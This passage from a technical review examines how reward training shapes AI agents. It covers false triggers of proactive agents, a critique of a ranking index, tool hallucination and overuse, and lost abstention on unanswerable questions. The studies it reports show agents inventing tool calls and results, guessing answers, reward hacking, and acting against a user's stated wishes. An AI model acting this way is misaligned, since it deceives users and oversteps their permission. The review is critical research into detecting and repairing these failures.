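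Gemini is a different model, and a lender may have privacy reasons for not sending it clients' calls, so this comparison is weak evidence about whether the training was worth doing for Qwen. But it shows that good timing on these calls doesn't require many false triggers. The ABCD+ results give more support to the view that the rise was acceptable. Every model there with a PT above 0.2 had an FTR of about 0.04 or more, as one would expect if it were hard to act early without false triggers.

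Ding and colleagues' results contradict their supporting claim that their trained models have a much lower FTR than models prompted with an action-state graph, a running record of the actions predicted so far. On ABCD+, the four models prompted with the graph had FTRs between 0.029 and 0.065, while the two trained models had 0.071 and 0.109. On Home Loan, the trained models again had the two highest FTRs.

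### The Proactiveness Ranking Index

The paper ranks models by a composite score, the Proactiveness Ranking Index (PRI), rather than by net value. The PRI combines AC, Max AC, PT, FTR, RAR and the "consistency difference", which is the gap between Max AC and AC as a share of AC. A large gap means the agent's best prediction at a turn is much better than its average one.

The first step rescales each measure within the group of models under comparison, so that the lowest value becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1:

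$$m' = \frac{m - \min(m)}{\max(m) - \min(m)}$$

The second step averages the rescaled measures into a consistency index and a timing index, reversing the two measures for which lower is better. $D$ is the difference in consistency.

$$\text{CI} = \frac{\text{AC}' + \text{MaxAC}' + (1 - D')}{3} \qquad \text{TI} = \frac{\text{PT}' + (1 - \text{FTR}') + \text{RAR}'}{3}$$

The last step takes their harmonic mean, which stays low if either index is low:

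$$\text{PRI} = \frac{2 \cdot \text{CI} \cdot \text{TI}}{\text{CI} + \text{TI}}$$

A model with 0.8 on both indices scores 0.8, while a model with 1.0 on one and 0.1 on the other scores 0.18. The calculation for Home Loan is as follows.

| | Gemini-2.5-flash, with reasoning | Trained on the timing rubric |
|---|---|---|
| PT, rescaled | 0.89 | 1.00 |
| FTR, rescaled and reversed | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| RAR, rescaled | 0.48 | 1.00 |
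| Timing index | 0.79 | 0.67 |
| Consistency index | 0.68 | 0.48 |
| PRI | 0.73 | 0.56 |

Even the paper's own index ranks Gemini first on Home Loan and the model trained on the timing rubric seventh of seventeen. On ABCD+, the trained model ranks first, with a score of 0.73.

The trained model's first place on ABCD+ depends on counting a higher RAR as better. RAR rises whenever the agent marks something ready, whether or not it should have, so a false trigger earns some credit along with its penalty. If the measures share a denominator, the credit cancels about 27% of the penalty on ABCD+ and 8% on Home Loan. Late ready marks get the same credit with no penalty, and the trained model makes many of them. If the timing index averages only PT and reversed FTR, the trained model's PRI on ABCD+ drops to 0.67, below the 0.70 of the untrained Qwen model with reasoning, and its rank falls from first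 to seventh.

Another problem is that rescaling makes the weight of a false trigger depend on which models are included. On ABCD+, leaving RAR aside, the spread of PT and FTR across the models makes one false trigger count the same as 1.8 well-timed actions. Removing the three entries for GPT-4.1-mini, a weak model that the main results omit, lowers this to 0.9, even though the customers and refunds are the same.

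A model's PRI also depends on which models it is compared with. The same model, trained on the timing rubric, scores 0.56 on Home Loan when grouped with untrained models and 0.42 when grouped with models trained on other rewards. Ding and colleagues warn that PRI is relative and that scores from different groups aren't comparable. PRI can help rank a fixed list of models, but it can't show whether a particular rise in FTR was worth it.

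### What does a false trigger cost?

Whether the rise in false triggers was acceptable depends mostly on what happens when the agent triggers. If a suggestion appears at the side of the screen, a false trigger takes a moment of the user's attention. In *Assistance or Disruption?* (2025), a study of an assistant that offers programmers unrequested help, programmers engaged with 53% of 398 interventions and did not respond to 35%, while the other 12% disrupted their work. That is about 4.4 engagements per disruption. If every engagement helped the programmer, which is optimistic, the assistant would be worth having unless one disruption did more harm than 4.4 engagements did good.

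Even when an assistant only makes suggestions, the harm from a false trigger depends on its timing. Kuo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Developer Interaction Patterns with Proactive AI*, put an assistant into a commercial code editor and followed 15 professional developers for five working days. The developers engaged with 52% of the offers made after they had committed code, but dismissed 62% of those made just after they had declined an AI edit. The second figure is imprecise because it comes from only 39 offers, but engagement with them stayed low throughout the study. One developer called dismissing the dialog "annoying", and only 27% rated the assistant's suggestions as reliable.

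Placement matters too. In *Designing Proactive Thought Partners for Writing* (2026), writers found suggestions unobtrusive when they appeared beside the text and faded. The writers were more hesitant to let the AI carry out suggestions meant to make them reflect.

People also seem to forgive some mistakes more easily than others. *Pro²Assist* (2026) tested an assistant that watches through a wearable camera and guides people through tasks step by step. Three participants noticed that it sometimes spoke when it should have stayed silent, but they didn't mind because it was mostly giving reminders early, not saying something unrelated. ProActor's FTR leaves out early triggers, which these participants tolerated, so the false triggers behind its 247% and 520% increases are probably worse than average for users.

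Even a reversible action can do harm beyond the effort of undoing it, because the user may trust the agent less afterwards. Oh, Do and colleagues (2026), in *Foundations of Proactive Agents*, asked 30 people to read records of an agent's behaviour over a simulated week and rate their trust in it on a five-point scale. In one scenario, the user has told the agent to ask before adding anything to a calendar. It asks on day 2, but on day 4 it adds a 15-minute language review session without asking, at a free time and with the right content. Across the scenarios, trust fell by an average of 1.86 points when the agent went from respecting the user's wishes to ignoring them, and rose by 1.27 when it went back. When the agent behaved well, then badly, then well again, trust started at 4.43 and ended at 3.43, although participants rated the final action as appropriate.

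The participants read about an agent rather than using one, so real users might be more or less forgiving. But the results cast doubt on the net value formula, which assigns each action a fixed value and adds up the values. The calendar entry would count as a well-timed action under PT and add to the net value, yet it made people trust the agent less. A loss of trust also lowers the value of later correct actions, because users check them or turn the agent off.

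Participants in the same study did not always welcome early help. They accepted correct help in only 27% of cases when it competed with what they were doing, but in 98% of cases when the agent did the work overnight, even though the result needed correcting.

Ding and colleagues advise developers to get explicit consent before an agent does anything irreversible, such as submitting an application or initiating a transaction. They also want a human professional to be able to delay or cancel whatever the agent proposes. With these safeguards, a loan application triggered by mistake would only appear as a question on a loan officer's screen, and a break-even cost of 2.3 looks easy to meet. But a correct trigger is also worth less, because the officer still has to read and approve it. If the officer had to confirm every ready mark, fewer than one in five of the marks on Home Loan would be for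 a well-timed action.

*Proactive Computing* (2026) takes a more cautious position. It recommends that systems avoid high-risk actions when their confidence is low, and it considers conservative behaviour preferable to excessive automation in many cases. This conflicts with treating a near-zero FTR as a failure only if one standard has to cover every action. An agent could reasonably be quick to pull up an account and very slow to submit an application. (Setting a separate threshold for each cost is a matter for the section on prevention.)

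FTR counts a stray suggestion and a mistaken loan application equally, and the paper doesn't report which actions the false triggers were. Suppose the agent acts without confirmation and a well-timed action has a benefit of 1. If 98 of every 100 false triggers are stray suggestions with a harm of 0.1 each, and the other two are loan applications with a harm of 100 each, the average harm is 2.1. This is just under the break-even value of 2.3 on Home Loan, so training was worthwhile. If three of every 100 are loan applications, the average harm rises to 3.1 and training was not worthwhile.

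## Does rewarding tool use make agents call tools they should not?

ProActor always had a catalogue of real actions to choose from. Deployed agents also get requests that none of their tools can handle, and they should say so when that happens. In *The Reasoning Trap*, Yin, Sha and colleagues (2025) trained a language model on tasks that require tools. Its score on those tasks doubled, but the share of impossible requests on which it made up a tool or a result rose from 35% to 90%.

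That experiment rewarded the final result of each task rather than the tool calls themselves, but the model could only solve the tasks by calling tools. Other groups that rewarded correct results found much smaller problems, or found that most of the benefit of training came with extra calls.

Tool hallucination means calling a tool that doesn't exist or can't do the job, or reporting a result that no tool returned. Tool overuse means calling a working tool for something the model could have answered unaided. Both are false triggers. Overuse mostly wastes time and money, but a hallucinated call can lead a customer to believe wrongly that a refund has gone through.

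### A test made of impossible requests

Yin and colleagues built their benchmark, SimpleToolHalluBench, using 296 tools from an existing agent safety test. The tools cover areas such as transport, healthcare and banking. ChatGPT-4o wrote two requests for each tool. Human reviewers then removed requests that a model could partly answer from its own knowledge.

In the no-tool test, the user names a tool, such as one that looks up restaurant addresses, but the model has no tools. In the distractor test, the user describes a task without naming a tool, and the model has one irrelevant tool. For example, a driver asks to switch to a different highway, and the only tool recalibrates the vehicle's sensors.

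Among cases where the model should decline, the hallucination rate is the share in which it acts anyway. Unlike ProActor's FTR, this rate doesn't depend on how common such cases are. If 50 of every 1,000 real requests had no matching tool, a rise from 35% to 90% would increase the number of invented responses from about 17 to 45.

DeepSeek-R1 judges the responses. It counts a direct answer as a hallucination even if the response never mentions a tool, because the tested model had no way to know the answer. The hallucination rate therefore includes made-up facts as well as made-up tool calls. The untrained model already hallucinated fairly often. In one response, it claimed to have used the restaurant tool and gave the address as "123 Delicious St, Foodville".

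### What the training changed

Yin and colleagues used Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which is half the size of the model in ProActor. They trained it with GRPO on SynTool, a synthetic dataset in which each task comes with the tools needed to solve it. They followed an existing recipe, ReCall, in which the model writes out its reasoning before it calls a tool.

| Model | Reward on SynTool | Hallucination, no tool | Hallucination, distractor |
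|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.22 | 34.8% | 54.7% |
| Trained without a reasoning step | 0.28 | 41.4% | 63.6% |
| Trained with a reasoning step | 0.45 | 90.2% | 100% |
| The same, with an added instruction | 0.44 | 87.5% | 98.9% |
| The same, after preference training | 0.34 | 55.8% | 71.4% |

The model did get better at using tools. Its score rose from 13.6 to 23.5 on the multi-turn part of the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL), which uses tools and scenarios that were not in the training data. This is the pattern described in Section 1.

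A general decline in instruction following can't explain the rise in hallucinated tool use. The model's score fell from 62.4 to 59.8 on IFEval, which tests simple instructions, and from 60.8 to 59.4 on ComplexBench, which tests instructions that combine several constraints. These drops are small compared with the rise of 55 percentage points in hallucinated tool use.

SynTool contains no tasks that the model should decline, so a model loses no reward in training by always calling a tool. Ravikumar (2026) interprets the result this way in *The Missing "I Don't Know"*, a position paper, and argues that abstention is the missing skill. The paper reports no new experiment.

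### What do the controls rule out?

To test whether the model had overlearned the habit of calling tools, Yin and colleagues trained the same base model on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems that involve no tools. Hallucination rose on both tests as maths accuracy improved, so training on tool tasks isn't necessary for the effect. The judge's rule about direct answers complicates this result, because a model that has learned always to produce an answer would score worse on the benchmark even if it had no new tendency to call tools.

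The run without a reasoning step tests whether reinforcement learning on tool tasks alone raises hallucination. It used the same data, reward and settings as the main run, but hallucination rose by only 7 points with no tool and 9 with a distractor. The paper concludes that the rise is most closely associated with the reasoning step.

However, the model trained without reasoning learned much less. Its reward rose by 0.06, against 0.23 for the model that reasoned. For each 0.01 of extra reward, the no-tool rate rose by 1.1 points without reasoning and 2.4 with it. In the distractor test, the figures are 1.5 and 2.0, and the second would probably be higher if the rate hadn't already reached 100%. Reasoning still looks worse on this comparison, but the gap is far smaller than in the raw rates. Comparing the two models at equal reward would be fairer. The team saved a checkpoint of the reasoning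 run every 100 steps, so one with a reward near 0.28 may well exist.

The remaining controls test whether other ways of adding reasoning have the same effect. One is distillation, which trains a model on another model's outputs. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 hallucinated on 74.3% of no-tool requests and 78.7% of distractor requests, much more than Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct before training. High rates can therefore occur without direct reinforcement learning, but the two models differ in more than their reasoning.

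Switching a model's thinking mode on and off is a cleaner test because the weights stay the same. With thinking on, Qwen3-8B hallucinated on 56.8% of requests with a distractor tool, up from 36.2% with thinking off. The other three increases were much smaller. With no tool, Qwen3-8B's rate rose from 4.1% to 5.4%, which is four more requests out of 296. Qwen3-32B hallucinated on 11 more requests with no tool and 12 more with a distractor.

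The consistency of these differences is more convincing than their size. Yin and colleagues compared eight pairs of models or modes on both tests, and the reasoning version had the higher rate in all sixteen comparisons, although one difference was a single request. Rates were much lower in some larger models. Kimi-K2, with a trillion parameters, went from 1.0% to 4.4% in the no-tool test, so the jump to 90% is a poor guide to what a typical reasoning model does.

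*HalluWorld* (2026), a more recent test outside tool use, checks models' claims against a known reference world and found that reasoning had almost no overall effect on hallucination. GPT-5.5 hallucinated at a rate of 4.8% both with reasoning disabled and with a high reasoning budget. Claude Sonnet 4.6 went from 7.2% without reasoning to 8.1% at the maximum budget. The exception was causal questions, where its rate rose from 19.7% to 27.1%.

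Yu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination Across the Reasoning Lifecycle*, propose a stricter standard for claims of this kind. One specified change must raise reasoning ability and lower factual reliability, each by more than a margin chosen in advance:

$$\Delta R > \delta_R \quad \text{and} \quad \Delta F < -\delta_F$$

A review of 58 sources found no comparison of otherwise matched agents that shows, after accounting for statistical uncertainty, that one measure improved while reliability worsened. Yin's comparison of training with and without a reasoning step has roughly the right design. Adding the step raised reward by 0.17 and no-tool hallucination by 49 points. But the results have no confidence intervals, and reward on tool tasks measures reasoning only indirectly.

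### Looking inside the model

Yin and colleagues also looked for a cause in the model's internal activations. They used centered kernel alignment (CKA), which measures how similarly two models organise the same inputs:

$$\text{CKA}(K, L) = \frac{\text{HSIC}(K, L)}{\sqrt{\text{HSIC}(K, K) \cdot \text{HSIC}(L, L)}}$$

$K$ contains the similarity between each pair of inputs at some layer of the first model, and $L$ contains the same for the second. HSIC (the Hilbert-Schmidt Independence Criterion) measures how strongly $K$ and $L$ match. A CKA of 1 means the layers organise the inputs identically, and 0 means they have nothing in common.

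After training on maths, the model's internal representations of maths problems stayed similar to those from before training (CKA above 0.9), but its representations of tool requests changed more in the early and middle layers (CKA below 0.75). The paper describes this as a collapse of tool representations. If maths training damaged the model's handling of tools in particular, that would help explain why the model made up more tools.

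An appendix makes this explanation less convincing. In the model trained on tool tasks, CKA in the early layers fell to about 0.86 to 0.88 on both tool tasks and maths problems. This model hallucinated on 90% of no-tool requests, yet it shows no more disruption on tool inputs than on maths, although this check used solvable tasks instead of impossible requests. The asymmetry might only mean that a model changes more on inputs unlike its training data.

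A second analysis trained simple linear classifiers to tell correct responses from hallucinated ones using the model's activations. The best signal came from the residual stream, the running total to which each layer adds its output. From layer 20 onward, classifiers reading it were right more than 64% of the time, against an assumed chance level of 50%. Classifiers reading the outputs of individual attention and MLP blocks averaged 52% and 54%. The signal is real if the two kinds of response were equally common, but it is too weak for a dependable detector. The paper acknowledges that it does not have a complete causal account.

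### What did the repairs cost?

The simplest fix was to add a line to the prompt: "You must not use any tools that are not explicitly provided to you." This lowered the no-tool rate by less than 3 points and the reward by 0.01. It did even less in the distractor test, but there the prompt explicitly provides the irrelevant tool, so a model could misuse it without breaking the rule.

Preference training worked better. Yin and colleagues used Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which takes pairs of responses and makes the preferred one more probable relative to the other. When the tool was missing, the preferred response said so. They also included cases where the tool was available and the preferred response used it, so that the model wouldn't learn to refuse everything. DPO removed about 62% of the rise in hallucination that earlier training had caused, but it also removed 48% of the gain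 in reward.

The claim in the paper's abstract that reducing hallucination "unavoidably degrades utility" is too strong. Two repairs to one model can't establish it, and an earlier study had already found a counterexample. In *Reducing Tool Hallucination via Reliability Alignment*, Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) gave models two extra actions, one for asking to change tools and one for asking the user for missing details. They showed the models demonstrations of these actions, then applied DPO. Hallucinated calls by a Qwen2.5 model of the same size fell from 49.2% to 17.6%, and its pass rate on the tasks rose from 83.7% to 86.9%.

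Most of the reduction in hallucinated calls seems to have come from the demonstrations. Training on demonstrations alone reduced the rate to 25.7%, while DPO alone reduced it only to 45.4%. Yin's repair used DPO without first training on demonstrations, which may be one reason it had such large drawbacks. But Xu and colleagues started from models fine-tuned on demonstrations of tool use, and nobody has shown that their method would repair a model whose rate of hallucinated calls has already risen to 90% through reinforcement learning.

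Their study also includes the result closest to a failed replication. Two earlier reinforcement learning methods for tool use slightly lowered the Qwen model's hallucination rate, from 49.2% to 48.5% and 46.5%. But they also improved the model only slightly, raising the share of tasks it passed without a hallucinated result from 65.1% to 65.3% with one method and 67.3% with the other. If hallucination grows with how much the model learns from the reward, we would expect little increase here.

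In *ToolRLA* (2026), hallucinated calls fell from about 8% to under 1% after GRPO. The system listed every valid tool in the prompt, rejected unknown tool names with an error message, and included demonstrations of recovery from such errors. The result doesn't separate the effect of GRPO from that of these safeguards, but it shows that reinforcement learning on tool tasks can end with very few hallucinated calls.

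### More calls, and better answers

Tool overuse is harder to measure because the tools often help. In *ReTool*, Feng, Huang and colleagues (2025) trained a 32-billion-parameter model to solve competition maths problems with a code interpreter, and rewarded only correct answers. By the end of training, the model wrote code for nearly 98% of the problems. Its accuracy on the 2024 AIME, a hard school competition, reached 67%, against 40% for a model trained with reinforcement learning on text alone. In *Learning to Use Tools*, Xu and Wang (2026) found a similar pattern in a small arithmetic experiment that rewarded final answers. Calculator calls rose from fewer than one to about one per attempt, and accuracy reached 56.6% with the calculator, against 50.6% without it.

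Some of the extra calls in such models are still unnecessary. In *The Tool-Overuse Illusion*, Zeng, You and colleagues (2026) followed the ReTool recipe with smaller models as well. On competition problems, a 7-billion-parameter model went from 2.2 to 6.8 rounds of tool calls during training. They then continued training with a reward that deducted 0.05 for each call in a correct answer. The table gives accuracy, followed by the average number of calls.

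| Test | Before training | Correctness reward | Reward that charges for calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 61%, 1.5 calls | 92%, 2.2 calls | 92%, 0.3 calls |
| AIME 2024 | 10%, 1.4 calls | 40%, 4.5 calls | 36%, 2.3 calls |
| AIME 2025 | 3%, 1.5 calls | 23%, 8.6 calls | 24%, 2.5 calls |

On the easy GSM8K problems, the model could drop almost seven-eighths of its calls without losing accuracy. On the hard problems, it dropped about half its calls for AIME 2024, where accuracy may have suffered, and about 70% for AIME 2025. Rewarding correctness had taught the model something useful, but it had also taught the model to make many calls it didn't need.

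Zeng and colleagues also argue that tools harm accuracy on easy questions, but the evidence for this is weaker. They called a question easy if the model got it right in at least half of eight attempts without tools, then compared that same score with its score with tools. Some questions will have been classed as easy by luck, so their scores would tend to fall on a second try even if tools made no difference. The paper's claim that models trained by reinforcement learning call tools 65% more often than ordinary open models is also weakly supported. It rests on averages over different models, and the difference disappears when ReTool-32B is excluded.

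*Learning When Not to Act* (Chen, Tang and colleagues, 2026) found both useful and wasteful tool calls after GRPO training. On questions that require looking up several facts, a 7-billion-parameter model prompted to use tools made 2.5 calls per question and scored 11.2 out of 100 for overlap with the right answers. After GRPO, it made 2.9 calls and scored 46.8. With a modified reward that discouraged extra calls mainly on questions the model usually got right, it made 2.1 calls and scored 51.6. On maths, however, the modified reward didn't reduce the same model's calls.

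### Needless calls that depend on a cue

The experiment closest to Yin's in model and algorithm gave a much milder result. *Spurious Tool Use* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) also trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO, on 500 factual questions that usually needed a web search and 500 maths problems that usually needed Python. The reward depended only on the final answer. On competition-level maths problems, where a web search is no help, the model searched 0.4% of the time before training and about 2% afterwards. Unlike SynTool, this training set included many problems for which one of the tools was useless, which may have helped limit unnecessary searches.

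The problem appeared when the factual questions in training carried an irrelevant label that looked like a web index entry. The model learned to associate the label with searching. When the label appeared on GSM8K problems, the model searched on 40.1% of them, compared with 0.9% without it. Accuracy hardly differed, at 83.0% with the label and 84.4% without it, so scoring only the answers would not have shown most of the change.

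The maths problems carried labels that suggested code, but these caused no similar rise in needless Python calls. The model had improved at the factual questions during training but not at the maths, and Yang and colleagues suggest that a false association forms only around a tool the model has learned to use well. In a separate series, the cue was an instruction to put the final answer between answer tags. Searches on maths problems stayed rare when at most 70% of the training examples with this cue were paired with the search tool. Each setting had only one training run, so more runs could easily shift the exact cut-off. A penalty of 0.5 for each call that an LLM judge marked as unnecessary almost eliminated the needless searches, with no clear loss of accuracy.

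Rewarding correct answers can also make agents call tools too rarely. In *Visual Reasoning through Tool-supervised Reinforcement Learning* (2026), when only accuracy earned reward, a model that could zoom into and rotate images often skipped these tools and guessed from the original picture. The number of calls therefore doesn't measure whether the agent is calling tools well. *ToolVision* (2026) checks more directly when selecting training questions, by sampling sixteen answers to each question with the tools switched off and leaving out questions that the model always solves.

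## Does rewarding correct or approved answers make assistants answer when they should not?

Even without tools, an assistant can respond when it shouldn't, by answering a question that has no answer. In *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, Shi, Zhao and Song (2025) rewarded four language models for correct answers to maths problems. Afterwards, all four were less likely to say "I don't know" to unanswerable questions. On one set of such questions, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct declined to answer 30% before training and 8% after.

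The usual reward encourages guessing, so this result isn't surprising. It is harder to find a reward that encourages the model to decline some questions without teaching it to decline all of them. Rewards based on people's approval can also reinforce wrong answers, because people sometimes approve of them.

### What did the maths training change?

Shi and colleagues trained three Qwen2.5 models and one Llama model, with between 1.5 and 8 billion parameters, using PPO on about 40,000 competition problems. A correct answer earned 1, and anything else, including "I don't know", earned 0. Each problem came with an instruction to reply "I don't know" if the model didn't know the answer, but every problem in this run had an answer, so declining never earned a reward. The training data in the Reasoning Trap experiment also had no examples where declining earned a reward.

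After training, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct declined 8% of the unanswerable word problems, and the other three models declined no more than 1%. One problem asked which number someone had erased from a list of consecutive numbers, but left out where the list started. The trained model assumed that the list had 18 numbers and answered 37.

The test counted a response as declining only if the final answer was the exact phrase "I don't know", so a model that explained in other words that information was missing would count as having answered. If training also changed how the models word such responses, the rate of declining fell by less than the test measured.

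### Why guessing pays

Let $q$ be the probability that the model's answer is correct. If a correct answer earns 1 and both errors and "I don't know" earn 0, answering earns $q$ on average. Guessing therefore earns more on average than saying "I don't know" whenever $q$ is above 0, even if it is only 0.01.

A penalty for errors changes this. If a wrong answer costs $\lambda$, answering earns

$$q - \lambda(1 - q)$$

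on average, which is positive only when $q > \lambda / (1 + \lambda)$. To make declining the better choice below a chosen confidence $t$, developers can set

$$\lambda = \frac{t}{1 - t}.$$

The penalty for a wrong answer is 1 for a confidence threshold of 50%, 3 for 75% and 9 for 90%. With a penalty of 3, answering at 60% confidence has an expected score of 0.6 − 1.2 = −0.6, so the model should decline. At 80% confidence, the expected score is 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2, so it should answer.

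Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, propose that test instructions state the confidence threshold for answering and the penalty for a wrong answer. (The paper gives a penalty of 2 for a 75% threshold, but its formula gives 3.) Of the ten widely used benchmarks they examined, nine grade answers only as right or wrong. A developer who trains a model to decline when it is unsure will therefore usually see its published scores fall, even if users would prefer the new model.

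The derivation assumes that the model acts on an accurate estimate of $q$. A model that is right 60% of the time but estimates $q$ at 95% will still answer under a penalty of 3.

### Adding problems that have no answer

Shi and colleagues tried a simpler fix than a penalty. They used the model o3-mini to make solvable problems unanswerable, for instance by changing "20 white pebbles" to "more than 20". They replaced 10% of the training problems with these, and on them gave a reward of 1 for "I don't know" and 0 for any other answer. The results for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct were as follows.

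| Test | Ordinary training | With 10% unanswerable problems |
|---|---|---|
| Declined: UMWP, unanswerable word problems | 0.08 | 0.85 |
| Declined: SelfAware, unanswerable factual questions | 0.09 | 0.99 |
| Declined: rewritten competition problems | 0.02 | 0.90 |
| Correct: GSM8K, school maths | 0.90 | 0.85 |
| Correct: MATH-500, harder maths | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Correct: AMC23, competition maths | 0.57 | 0.50 |

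The original model declined only 30% of the unanswerable word problems, and the repaired model declined far more. Accuracy on GSM8K dropped by about 66 of 1,320 questions, too many to be chance. The drop on AMC23 was only about three of 40 questions, averaged over eight runs. But accuracy on AMC23 fell in all four models, by 0.03 to 0.10, which suggests that the repair lowers accuracy on hard problems.

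Faulty labels may explain part of the loss. When two authors checked a sample of the problems o3-mini had rewritten, about 13% failed. At that rate, roughly one in 77 training problems rewarded the model for declining to answer when an answer might have existed.

The fix also leaves part of the original incentive. Suppose the model thinks a problem has probability $u$ of being unanswerable, and that it has probability $c$ of solving it. Declining then earns $u$ on average and answering earns $c$. If the problem clearly has an answer, $u$ is near zero, so a wild guess still earns more on average than admitting ignorance. The training therefore teaches the model to notice missing information, but this reward can't fully explain the paper's claim that the models also learned the limits of their own knowledge.

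The SelfAware test used only unanswerable questions, so a model that declined almost every factual question would also score 0.99. The maths results rule out blanket refusal in maths, but there was no matching test with answerable factual questions.

The right proportion of unanswerable problems in training also varies by model. When 10% of training problems were unanswerable, the smallest model declined only 4% of the unanswerable word problems in testing. At 30%, it declined an average of about 90% across the three unanswerable tests. At 50%, Qwen2.5-7B's average accuracy on solvable problems fell from about 0.55 to 0.45.

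Later results on question answering are more encouraging. *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) found that training a model to refuse unanswerable questions was straightforward and didn't hurt its performance on other tasks. It also found that models rewarded for making fewer false statements learned to say less. *Abstain-R1* (2026) rewards the model for declining an unanswerable question and also for a useful clarification afterwards, since "I don't know" alone doesn't help the user fix the question.

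### The same repair in search agents

Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *To Answer or to Abstain*, gave unanswerable questions to agents that search Wikipedia before answering. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO, either directly or after supervised fine-tuning on 5,000 searches by a stronger model. In the table, accuracy is the share of all test questions answered correctly, and precision is the share of attempted answers that were correct.

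| Training | Declined | Accuracy | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct, no unanswerable questions | 0.5% | 47.2% | 47.4% |
| Direct, 10% unanswerable | 6.0% | 48.3% | 51.0% |
| Direct, 20% unanswerable | 29.3% | 42.5% | 57.8% |
| Direct, 30% unanswerable | 52.2% | 30.5% | 58.8% |
| After demonstrations, 30% unanswerable | 1.8% | 55.7% | 56.7% |
| Direct, fixed reward of 0.05 for declining | 99.9% | 0% | 0% |
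| After demonstrations, fixed reward of 0.2 for declining | 23.9% | 48.8% | 64.9% |
| After demonstrations, reward that depends on the question | 19.2% | 52.9% | 66.2% |

The fix that worked well in maths had too much effect or almost none, depending on the starting model. The effect was probably weak after training on demonstrations because GRPO can only reinforce what the policy samples. The agent trained on demonstrations declined 0.2% of test questions when its reinforcement learning included no unanswerable questions. If it declined as rarely in training, very few groups of rollouts contained a refusal to reward.

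The way GRPO compares rollouts within a group may explain the collapse to 99.9%. A reward of 0.05 should make declining worthwhile only when the agent has less than a 5% chance of being right. But if three of four rollouts in a group give wrong answers and one declines, the refusal gets an advantage of +1.73 whether its reward is 0.05 or 0.9. An agent that rarely finds the answer early in training will produce many such groups, and may learn to decline before it learns to search. Zhang and colleagues attribute the collapse to reward hacking but don't test that explanation.

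The approach that worked best sets the reward for declining separately for each question. Zhang and colleagues first measured how often an agent trained without refusals answered each question correctly, then gave a higher reward for declining the questions it usually got wrong. They also lowered the reward whenever the agent declined more often than expected across a batch. The resulting agent gave about 28 wrong answers per 100 questions, compared with about 44 under the same training with no reward for declining. Correct answers fell only from 55 to 53.

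Fixed rewards can work. In experiments on several models, *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) found that moderate rewards for "I don't know" reduced wrong answers without severely harming performance, particularly in larger models.

### How GRPO can erase the size of a penalty

*Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (He, He and colleagues, 2026) reports that a penalty can seem correct in theory and still have little effect. The goal was for one model to follow whatever confidence threshold the user puts in the prompt. Under the formula above, the penalty for errors should be 1 when the user asks for 50% confidence and 9 for 90%. An earlier attempt with GRPO used exactly this reward, but the trained model behaved the same at every threshold.

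The cause is the division by the group's standard deviation. Take a group in which one of four rollouts gives a wrong answer and the other three decline:

| | Wrong answer | Each refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Standard GRPO, penalty of 1 | −1.73 | +0.58 |
| Standard GRPO, penalty of 9 | −1.73 | +0.58 |
| Without the division, penalty of 1 | −0.75 | +0.25 |
| Without the division, penalty of 9 | −6.75 | +2.25 |

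In Section 2, a penalty of 0.01 produced the same −1.73 because standard GRPO ignores how far apart the rewards are when a group contains only two different ones. The penalty's size can matter only in groups that contain a correct answer, a wrong answer and a refusal, and He and colleagues found that such groups were rare and became rarer during training.

They removed the division but kept the subtraction of the mean. Very large penalties then made training unstable, so they also multiplied all the rewards by a factor that shrinks as the threshold rises. The factor scales gains and losses equally, so it doesn't change when answering has a higher expected reward than not answering. They introduced it gradually because applying it at full strength from the start left the model unable to distinguish the thresholds.

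With these changes, a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model responded to the threshold. As the requested confidence rose from 10% to 90%, the share of questions it declined rose from about 19% to 49%, and its accuracy on those it answered rose from about 68% to 81%. When the prompt required an answer to every question, its average accuracy was 46.6%, close to the 47.1% of a model trained only for correctness. When the team put the division back, the model stopped responding to the threshold, which is good evidence for their explanation.

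The model's average accuracy of 81% was still below the 90% users requested, and it did much worse on obscure facts. On SimpleQA-Verified, a test of such facts, its accuracy was on average 38 percentage points below the requested level, compared with 39 for the model trained only for correctness. It declined more of these questions than the other model did, but the answers it gave were hardly more reliable.

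### Rewarding accurate confidence

A model can also answer and state how sure it is, instead of only choosing between answering and declining. Calibration is how well stated confidence matches accuracy. If a model is well calibrated, about 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence are correct. Expected calibration error (ECE) groups answers by stated confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy across the groups.

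Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, added confidence to the reward. Let $z$ be 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and let $s$ be the stated confidence. The reward is

$$R = z - (s - z)^2.$$

The squared term is the Brier score, which weather forecasters have used since the 1950s. A wrong answer given with 90% confidence earns −0.81, while the same answer given with 10% confidence earns −0.01.

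If the answer has a probability $q$ of being correct, the expected reward is highest when the model states $s = q$. The expected reward is then

$$q - q(1 - q) = q^2.$$

This rises with $q$, so the model also earns the most by choosing the answer most likely to be right. Some other scoring rules lack this property. Suppose the model's best answer has a 30% chance of being correct. Under the Brier term, giving that answer with 30% confidence earns 0.09 on average, while giving a deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence earns 0. If the reward used a logarithmic penalty instead, the first answer would earn about −0.31 on average, so the model would earn more by giving the deliberately wrong one.

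Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B with a version of GRPO on 20,000 examples from HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs. They removed one or both of the relevant paragraphs from two thirds of the examples, so the model often lacked information it needed. The last two columns show averages over six other tests, including maths and general knowledge.

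| Model | Accuracy, HotpotQA | ECE, HotpotQA | Accuracy, other tests | ECE, other tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Correctness reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Correctness and confidence | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

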